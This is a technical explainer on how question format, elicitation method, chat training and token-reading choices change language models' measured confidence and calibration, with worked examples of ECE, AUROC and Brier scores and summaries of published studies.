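# How Question Format and Elicitation Method Change Language Models' Assessment of Their Own Correctness

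## What is measured when a model judges its own answers

A language model's self-assessment is a score for how likely its answer is to be correct. Software can use the score to withhold doubtful answers or send them to a person for checking, but this works only if higher scores go with correct answers. Researchers have found that the score depends heavily on how they ask the question and how they measure the model's confidence, so the same model can seem good at detecting its own errors in one experiment and bad at it in another.

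### One question in four formats

The table puts a single trivia question to a model in four ways.

| Format | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered question | What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth | B |
| Free-form answer | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
| True/false about a proposed answer | What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Canberra. Is it (A) true or (B) false? | A |
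| Answer with a percentage | What is the capital of Australia? Answer briefly and add how likely the answer is to be right. | Canberra, 90% |

The first three layouts follow *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The last resembles a prompt that Kim and Kang (2026) gave to a set of open models in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. All four rows concern the same fact, but the tasks differ. In the lettered version, the model only has to compare four candidates. The free-form version gives no candidates, so the model has to produce the name itself. The true/false version supplies one candidate, which the same model may have written a moment earlier, and asks the model to judge that candidate alone.

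### Tokens, softmax and temperature

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The program running the model then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. When the text stops just before the answer to a question with lettered options, the model has already assigned a probability to each letter. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 4, 1 and 0. If we ignore all other tokens and rescale the probabilities to sum to 100%, the four letters get 11%, 83%, 4% and 2%, and the letter probability of the chosen answer, B, is 0.83.

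Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2.5$, the 83% on option B drops to 51%, but B stays in front because dividing by a positive number cannot change the order of the logits. The method therefore changes how confident a model appears without changing its answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized it as a fix for overconfident classifiers, using labelled examples kept out of training to choose one $T$ for all predictions. On one 110-layer image classifier, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the method doesn't require logits, since raising each probability to the power $1/T$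 and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same probabilities.

Temperature also controls how varied a model's text is. At $T = 1$, the program draws tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities. Near $T = 0$, it picks the most likely token almost every time.

It also matters whether the probabilities come from a base model or a chat model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such a model's confidence to roughly match its accuracy. If a model puts 70% on its favoured answers to some kind of question but is right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its prediction error. If that shift is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during training. A chat model is a base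 model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. The argument does not carry over, because that reward depends on the reply, not on whether the probabilities behind it were accurate.

### Four ways of reading the confidence

The most direct elicitation method is to read token probabilities. For a lettered question this means the letter probability, which often matches accuracy well. For a free-form answer it means the answer-string probability, the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

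$$p(\text{answer}) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question}, \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{t-1})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $L$-th root, where $L$ is the number of tokens, but this doesn't correct for differences in wording. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer, yet the model splits its probability between them, whereas in the lettered question the single token B covers every wording. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the output probability is the only one of these signals that exists by construction. The others must be elicited or computed.

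P(True) is a score obtained from a true/false prompt. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer a question, pasted its answer into a second prompt as the proposed answer, and measured the probability the model assigned to "True". In their layout "True" was option (A), so the model could judge a free-form answer with a single letter. Others run the second prompt many times and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses both versions. The basic prompt does not identify the proposed answer as the model's own.

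Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly certain". Measuring it requires only the text of the reply, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes it as the dominant approach when researchers have no access to a model's internals. But the model generates this statement token by token, like the rest of its text, and it need not match the probability of the answer it accompanies.

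Sampling agreement measures how consistently a model answers a question, without asking it to rate its own correctness. The researcher asks the same question many times at a temperature above zero, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group's share as the score. If seven of ten replies name Canberra, in whatever words, the score is 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues group the replies with a second language model, which reduces each one to a short standard answer. The method requires many runs per question, grouping mistakes can distort the score, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time still scores 1.

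### Calibration, and telling right from wrong

A good score could mean two things. One is calibration: of the answers that get 70% confidence, 70% are right. Formally, a score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

With a finite number of answers nobody can check every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, each weighted by its share of the $n$ answers:

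$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect. ECE values from separate papers are not strictly comparable because papers bin predictions differently. For example, Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

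The other meaning is discrimination, whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it. It has a simple reading as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

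AUROC is 0.5 when the scores separate correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, and 1 when they separate them perfectly. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

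$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a constant score of 0.5 always earns 0.25.

A small example shows how far apart these measures can be. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. One method gives every answer a score of 0.6. All ten land in the same bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so ECE is 0. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and all 24 are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. A second method gives 0.95 to each right answer and 0.85 to each wrong one. Every pair now comes out in the correct order, and AUROC is 1. With ten equal-width bins, however, the six right answers sit in the top bin with a gap of 0.05, and the four wrong ones sit in the next bin down with a gap of 0.85:

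$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.37$$

| Scores given | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 if right, 0.85 if wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

The constant score has the better ECE because it matches the share of right answers, about six in ten, but it can't show which six are right. With the second method, a cut-off at 0.9 would pick out all the right answers, but a reader who took 0.85 at face value would trust four wrong ones. The constant method also has the better Brier score here. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) makes the same point with a more extreme case, in which right answers get 100% confidence and wrong ones get 99%. A paper that reports only calibration, or only how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, is therefore incomplete.

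The result in this example also depends on the number of bins. With five equal-width bins instead of ten, all the answers from the second method fall into the same bin and its ECE drops to 0.31. The choice of bins seems to matter less on real data. When Kim and Kang replaced their ten-bin ECE with three other estimators, the difference between the two kinds of confidence they were comparing changed by at most 0.027 on average.

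### Accuracy and lucky guesses

ECE has a weakness that matters whenever two formats differ in difficulty. Take a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. All its answers fall in one bin, and

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|$$

A model that always reports 0.9 has an ECE of 0 on questions it gets right 90% of the time and 0.3 on questions it gets right 60% of the time, even though its confidence is the same on both. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, tested how much such differences in accuracy distort comparisons between models. They reweighted the stronger model's results, counting right answers less and wrong answers more, until its accuracy equalled the weaker model's. With stated confidence, this reversed the ECE ranking in 53% of their comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. Their experiments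 compare models, but the same arithmetic applies to a single model that is more accurate with answer options than without.

Kim and Kang treat AUROC as independent of accuracy, and it is in the sense that adding more right answers with the same distribution of scores leaves it unchanged. Servajean and Servajean object that a model which is better at the task usually has more information to base its confidence on, so its AUROC can rise without any improvement in self-assessment. I think both are right, because the first claim is about how AUROC is calculated and the second is about what can raise it in practice.

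Psychologists use a measure, meta-d′, that corrects for skill at the task, but it assumes a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli argues that it has no proper meaning for free-form answers, where the model makes no such choice.

Options also make luck possible. A model that knows nothing and picks among four letters is right 25% of the time, and on a true/false question half the time. Guessing a free-form answer is almost never right, because the guess has to land on one name among thousands. Researchers can correct accuracy for this. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) applies the standard formula for four options,

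$$a_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{a - \tfrac{1}{4}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{4}}$$

which turns a raw accuracy of 70% into 60%. The correction covers blind guessing only. A model can also rule out implausible options or work backwards from them, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer items from popular benchmarks without seeing the question at all.

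A model's confidence should therefore differ somewhat between formats. A model that knows nothing about Australia is perfectly calibrated if it puts 25% on each of four answer options for the capital, and also if it puts close to zero on any name it comes up with unaided. A model that knows only that the capital is neither Sydney nor Perth should be 50% sure of Canberra when the only other remaining option is Melbourne, and less sure when Adelaide, Brisbane and Hobart are also possible.

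Some differences in score do not come from any difference in the answers. Kim and Kang took answers that five models had already given and changed only the text that came before each answer when they read its token probability. The average score rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer, though the answers and their correctness stayed the same. It is therefore necessary to check whether a self-assessment score reflects the model's knowledge or how the question was asked.

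## Why the probabilities of option letters match accuracy

The probabilities that base models give to option letters are among the best-calibrated self-assessments researchers have found. Training and the question format each explain part of this, but some published charts make the probabilities look closer to accuracy than they are.

### From the prompt to a confidence

The usual prompt gives the question, then the options with their letters, and ends with the word "Answer:". The researcher runs the model once over this text and reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. To turn its probability into a confidence, the researcher divides it by the total for all four letters:

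$$\text{letter probability of B} = \frac{p(\text{B})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B}) + p(\text{C}) + p(\text{D})}$$

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.72, the other letters a combined 0.08, and all other tokens 0.20. The letters' probabilities add up to 0.80, and dividing B's probability by this total gives 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with every letter's probability divided by ten.

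| Next token | Probability | Rescaled | One tenth | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | – | 0.92 | – |

In the second case the model would probably not have replied with a letter, yet B still gets 0.90. Rescaling keeps only the ratios between the letters, so the rescaled probabilities rank the options against each other, but you can't tell from them whether any option is right. They would still sum to one if the correct option were removed. That is why Kadavath and colleagues also tried "none of the above" as an option.

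Most of the discarded probability seems to concern the form of the reply. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, split the probability of a reply $y$ to a question $x$ into two factors, where $F$ is the format of the reply, such as "start with a letter":

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F) \times p(F \mid x)$$

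The probability a model gives an option letter depends on its uncertainty about the answer and its uncertainty about how to begin its response. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to one removes the second. He and colleagues did not rescale, and they found that base models from the Llama family put little total probability on the letters when the prompt held no worked examples, so the models' confidence was too low and their ECE was high. Five worked examples, each answered with a letter, raised the total and brought confidence close to accuracy. Writing the labels as "(A)" and supplying the opening parenthesis also helped, because uncertainty about format then mostly affected the probability of the parenthesis rather than that of the letter after it. He and colleagues assume that a base model's probabilities are calibrated once the format is settled. Their results with five examples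 fit that assumption but don't prove it.

A smaller detail also changes the numbers. Many models have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space in front. A researcher can end the prompt with a space and read the first, or end it at the colon and read the second. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, without worked examples in the prompt. These are some of its base models, with ECE calculated from the chosen letter only:

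| Base model | Accuracy (space joined to letter) | ECE, space in prompt | ECE, space joined to letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 24% | 0.120 | 0.041 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39% | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71% | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83% | 0.011 | 0.007 |

Tokenizing the space together with the letter matches how these models normally split text, and it lowered ECE for most of the 15 models in the study. Other parts of the setup also matter, since *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.036 for the same Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

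GPT-Neo's accuracy of 24% is no better than guessing, but its ECE is low because its average confidence is also low, at most about 28%. The larger models in the table have a similar or lower ECE at much higher accuracy, so their confidence must be higher too.

### The first broad test

Kadavath and colleagues established the result in 2022 with four base models, which had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, and four other benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logic problems). They tested BIG-Bench both with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five (five-shot). The examples came from the test sets themselves, and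 on BIG-Bench they always came from the same subtask as the question.

The largest models were well calibrated on all five benchmarks. Calibration was typically good even zero-shot. Adding five examples to the prompt improved it, and larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. LogiQA was hard for these models and TruthfulQA is designed to mislead them, but the 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities stayed close to its accuracy on both.

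Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable link between a model's accuracy on a BIG-Bench task and its calibration on that task. This suggests that confidence fell on difficult tasks roughly as much as accuracy did.

They also compared their lettered format with BIG-Bench's default one, which lists the options without letters, each after the word "choice:", and requires the model to write out the text of the option it picks. Calibration was poorer in the default format. The model sees the options in both formats, so seeing them cannot explain the difference. The formats differ in their labels and in the length of the reply, which is a single letter in the lettered format and often several tokens in the default one.

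### Why letters should be calibrated

Researchers have proposed four reasons for the close match: the way base models are trained, the single-token answer, the lack of competing wordings, and the model's ability to see the options. These reasons partly overlap, and no experiment has tested all four separately.

Training rewards a model for accurate probabilities. At each position in the training text, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take a group of two-option questions that look alike to the model, and suppose that A is the right letter in 60% of them. If the model puts probability $p$ on A, its average penalty is

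$$L(p) = -0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1 - p)$$

The average penalty is 0.98 at $p = 0.9$, 0.70 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.67 at $p = 0.6$, which is the minimum. It rises whether the model overstates or understates its confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general form, in which the average penalty equals a fixed amount plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it is zero only when the two match.

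This argument covers only text like the training text, and exam questions are a small part of that. Nakkiran and colleagues must therefore also assume that a base model has no easy improvement left on each benchmark, as well as on its training text overall. The frequencies in the training text also reflect what people wrote, which may be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say.

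Training can more easily make a model's probabilities match its accuracy when the answer is a single token. To correct overconfidence in a letter, the model only has to change one set of next-token probabilities. With a written-out answer, it would have to start adjusting probabilities at the first word, so it would need some estimate of the answer it was going to give before writing it. Lettered questions are therefore the simplest case for the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues.

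Letters also avoid the competition between wordings that lowers the probability of a free-form answer.

Showing the options gives the model the possible answers and their exact wording. Kadavath and colleagues consider this crucial, and expect poor calibration without it because a model cannot predict whether an option will be worded "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president". In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured part of this effect by adding up the probability that six models gave to the listed answers. Showing the options in the prompt raised the total substantially, and so did worked examples.

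They also worked out that the leftover probability cannot change which option has the highest probability if it is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. In the example above, the leftover is 0.20 and the gap between B and C is 0.68. Even if all of the leftover came from other ways of expressing C, C would reach only 0.24, compared with 0.72 for B. For models trained to follow instructions, the leftover could have changed the chosen answer in at most 5% of cases when the prompt included the options and two worked examples.

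However, showing the options in the prompt can raise the total probability a model assigns to them without improving its accuracy. Two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, became substantially less accurate when the prompt showed the options.

### Linking an option's text to its letter

In the lettered format, a model can favour the right text but not the letter next to it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) uses the term "symbol binding" for the ability to connect an option's text with its letter. The paper gives an example in which GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, was asked a question with the options A) pizza, B) lollipop and C) French beans, and chose A. When pizza and French beans were swapped, it still chose A. Its letter probabilities evidently reflected a preference for the letter A more than a preference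 for one of the foods.

To measure binding, Robinson and colleagues put the options in every possible order and recorded which option the model chose in each. The score is the share of orders in which the model picked its most frequent choice. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways. A model that always answers A picks each option in six of them and scores 25%, while a model that picks the same option in every order scores 100%, even if that option is wrong. On 100 school-level science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on code, and InstructGPT by training it further on following instructions. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model scored about twice as high as GPT-3.

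Letters helped only when binding was good. Robinson and colleagues compared the lettered format with an older method that hides the list of options, calculates the probability of each option's text separately and picks the most probable option. The table gives accuracy on the full set of 500 science questions. For the older method, it uses the best of three ways to adjust the text probabilities.

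| Model | Text of each option scored separately | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

GPT-3 was less accurate when it answered with letters, even though this format makes each answer a single token, avoids competition between different wordings of the same answer, and shows the model all the options. So these features are not enough for accuracy if the model can't also match each letter to its option, which is called binding. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not show how binding affects calibration.

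Robinson and colleagues suspected that models need further training, on code or human preferences, to bind letters to options well. Later work on Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, suggests that ordinary training on text can be enough. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used a test that requires almost no knowledge. They told the model that corn is yellow, asked what colour corn is and listed four colours, so the model only had to find the letter beside "yellow". They tested versions of the 7-billion-parameter base model saved at different points in its training. Accuracy rose from near chance after 80,000 training steps to near 100% after 100,000. Some versions that passed this test still did poorly on harder benchmarks, which suggests that a wrong answer there can come from missing knowledge even when binding works.

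Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching to find where binding happens inside a model. They ran a model on two versions of a question, one with the correct option under A and the other with it under B. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer replaced the model's internal state at the last token with the state from the second run. If the answer changed from A to B, that layer held the information about which letter to choose.

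In the instruction-trained version of Olmo 7B, layer 24 of 32 had this effect. Most of it came from a single attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Later layers mainly raised the probability of the letter already selected. The pattern was similar on the colour test and on harder benchmarks. When the labels were unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, the model at first favoured A to D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the given labels only around layer 29.

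The saved versions of Olmo also show that binding affects confidence separately from accuracy. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model usually ranked the correct letter first on the colour test, but the logits of the four letters were close together, so the top letter's probability was modest. The gap widened with further training. A low letter probability can therefore result from a weak link between an answer's text and its letter, even when the model has little doubt about the answer. In the fully trained model, the gaps were smaller and more variable on harder benchmarks than on the colour test, even for correct answers, which is also what we would expect if the model were less certain on difficult questions.

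A model with weak binding can still be calibrated. Suppose a model identifies the right option 90% of the time but connects its chosen option to that option's letter only 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other three letters at random. It would give the right letter about 73% of the time. Training would push its letter probabilities towards 73%, because they predict the letter and not the underlying fact. These probabilities would be calibrated but would understate how often the model identifies the right answer.

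In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models still favoured particular options after training on lettered questions. They attribute this mainly to weak binding. The bias fell significantly when they also trained the models on the text of the options.

### Counting every option or only the chosen one

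Each four-option question yields four probabilities, and researchers differ on which of them to check. Some compare only the probability of the chosen letter with how often the choice is right. Others pool all four, treating each option as a separate prediction that is either correct or incorrect. Pooling is useful for checking whether options given 5% are right 5% of the time, but it makes calibration look better than checking only the chosen letter does, which can mislead readers who mainly want to know whether to trust the chosen answer.

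Three quarters of the pooled predictions are about wrong options, and many of these are easy to reject. A model that gives "Perth" 1% as the capital of Australia adds a nearly perfect prediction to the pool. Rescaling also forces the four probabilities to average 25%, which is the share of options that are correct. If the model puts too much probability on its chosen answers, it must put too little on the other options, so the pooled predictions cannot be too high or too low on average.

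A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let a model give its chosen option a confidence of $c$ on every question, split the remainder evenly among the other $k - 1$ options, and be right a fraction $a$ of the time. If the chosen and rejected options fall into separate bins, then

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{chosen}} = |a - c|, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{k}|a - c| + \frac{k-1}{k}\left|\frac{1-a}{k-1} - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right| = \frac{2}{k}|a - c|$$

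If a model is 90% confident in its answers and 70% accurate, the calibration error for the chosen options is 0.20. Pooling all the options, chosen and unchosen, cuts the error to 0.10 with four options per question and to 0.04 with ten, though the model's answers and its confidence in them are the same.

The calibration charts in Kadavath and colleagues (2022) pool all options into equally filled bins, so on a four-option benchmark most of the points describe options the model rejected. The charts therefore overstate how far to trust a chosen letter. Their ECE uses only the chosen option, which they note gives a larger error than pooling would, so their finding that ECE falls with model size does not depend on pooling. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) pools all four options in its ECE on MMLU, so its figures are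 not directly comparable with those in *Mind the Gap*.

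## Letter probabilities in chat models and after written reasoning

Letter probabilities closely match accuracy in base models that answer immediately with a letter. Most people use chat models, which often begin with a sentence and increasingly reason at length before choosing. Either behavior can break the match, as can the training that turns a base model into a chat model, even when the question and options stay the same.

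### What further training does

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of this training from that of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the model's. They gave MMLU questions to six open models, each with a base and a chat version, in three set-ups: the base model with plain text, the chat model with the same plain text, and the chat model with its template. The text always ended with "Answer:", which began the model's turn in the third set-up. A letter was therefore a natural next token in all three.

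| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat without template | ECE, chat with template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% | 58% |
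| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% | 74% |

On average, the training raised ECE by 0.131 and the template added 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with the training and another 1.1 with the template. Within each family the smaller model was worse calibrated, but family mattered at least as much as size, since the chat version of Gemma 3 27B has a higher ECE than the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

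Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as pooled over all four options, but the figures look more like ECE for the chosen letter alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly. If it had been completely certain every time, its ECE would be 0.42 for the chosen letters and only 0.21 pooled over all options. The published value is 0.421, so the model seems to have put nearly all its probability on one letter in almost every question, including those it got wrong.

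A simplified case shows why reward can do this. Take again the group of two-option questions where A is right 60% of the time, and suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a right letter and 0 for a wrong one. A model that puts probability $p$ on A earns on average

$$R(p) = 0.6p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, whereas the penalty used to train base models is lowest at $p = 0.6$. Real chat training rewards more than correctness, but Kadavath and colleagues give the same general explanation: reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward.

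Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example conversations, and a version trained further by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the explanation, since imitation training uses the same kind of penalty as base training. However, the experiment measured agreement among written answers rather than letter probabilities.

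The sharpening also appears in a newer model, on the first token of its solutions to grade-school maths problems. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. However, it solved about as many problems when the researchers made it start with one of its less likely tokens. In the base version, the probabilities were spread more evenly, and less likely first tokens led to fewer correct solutions.

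### What a temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a chat model they had made from their own base models with RLHF. The model's letter probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. We would expect this if training had mainly stretched the gaps between the logits by a similar factor everywhere. Temperature scaling is still a standard baseline. For example, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares a newer repair with it on four chat models chosen for their poor calibration.

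Temperature scaling can't move the right letter ahead of a wrong one, and a single temperature can't correct overconfidence that differs between subjects. Suppose a model puts 0.99 on its chosen letter in both geography and law, splits the rest evenly over the other three letters, and is right on 90% of the geography questions but only 60% of the law questions. A temperature of 2.5 lowers every 0.99 to 0.76. With equal numbers of questions in each subject, overall accuracy is 75%, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 14 points too low in geography and 16 points too high in law.

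Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct. The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues at least suggest that different chat models would need quite different temperatures.

### Overconfident, but still informative

Chat models' letter probabilities can still help sort right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks with two prompts each. They let the model write its reply, found the answer letter in it, and recorded that token's probability without rescaling. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration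 error was −0.21, not statistically significant).

Discrimination did improve with accuracy (correlation 0.83). Average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. Among the ten most accurate models, AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in AUROC, since Mixtral 8x7B was right more often than Llama 3 8B (69% against 59%) yet had a lower AUROC (0.62 against 0.71).

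To show a practical use, Plaut and colleagues let models decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost $c$ points, and declining earned nothing. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, answering pays off when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With calibrated probabilities, the formula gives a cut-off of 0.5 for $c = 1$ and 0.67 for $c = 2$. An overconfident model needs a higher cut-off that can't be calculated from the formula. Plaut and colleagues therefore chose cut-offs using 20 questions with known answers, which was enough to improve scores substantially for both penalties. They conclude that chat training distorts the information in these probabilities but doesn't erase it. They tested models from 2023 and 2024.

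### When the reply does not begin with a letter

Many researchers read the letter probabilities at the first token instead of searching the reply for its letter. This method fails if the model is about to write "Sure" or "The answer is".

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this reading disagreed with what the model went on to write. They told six chat models to pick one option and give only a single letter, then used a trained classifier to find the choice in the full reply. These are the results on MMLU:

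| Chat model | First token and reply disagree | Accuracy by reply | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Llama 2 7B, the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer about half the time. On survey questions about public issues, the disagreement reached 66.2%, partly because the model often refused to give an opinion. Showing the expected format with a sample question could also skew the first-token probabilities. After a sample question answered "C", the most probable first-token letter for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

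In the follow-up *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found an even larger gap for Gemma 7B, which was right on 50.8% of MMLU questions by its written answers and 30.2% by its first tokens. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so they tried reading its third token instead. The third-token answers were slightly more stable when the prompt varied, but still less stable than the written answers.

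These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked whether the most likely first token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. They then tried an answer stem, beginning the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and reading the next token. The calibration error in the table is a variant of ECE with bins that adapt to the data.

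| Chat model, on MMLU | Top token is a letter | Same, with stem | Calibration error | Same, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |

The stem lowered the error for all four models, but it doesn't undo the effects of chat training. Qwen2 7B opened with a letter far more often than the others and still had the highest calibration error. A letter at the start can also mislead, because "A" may be the first word of a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C".

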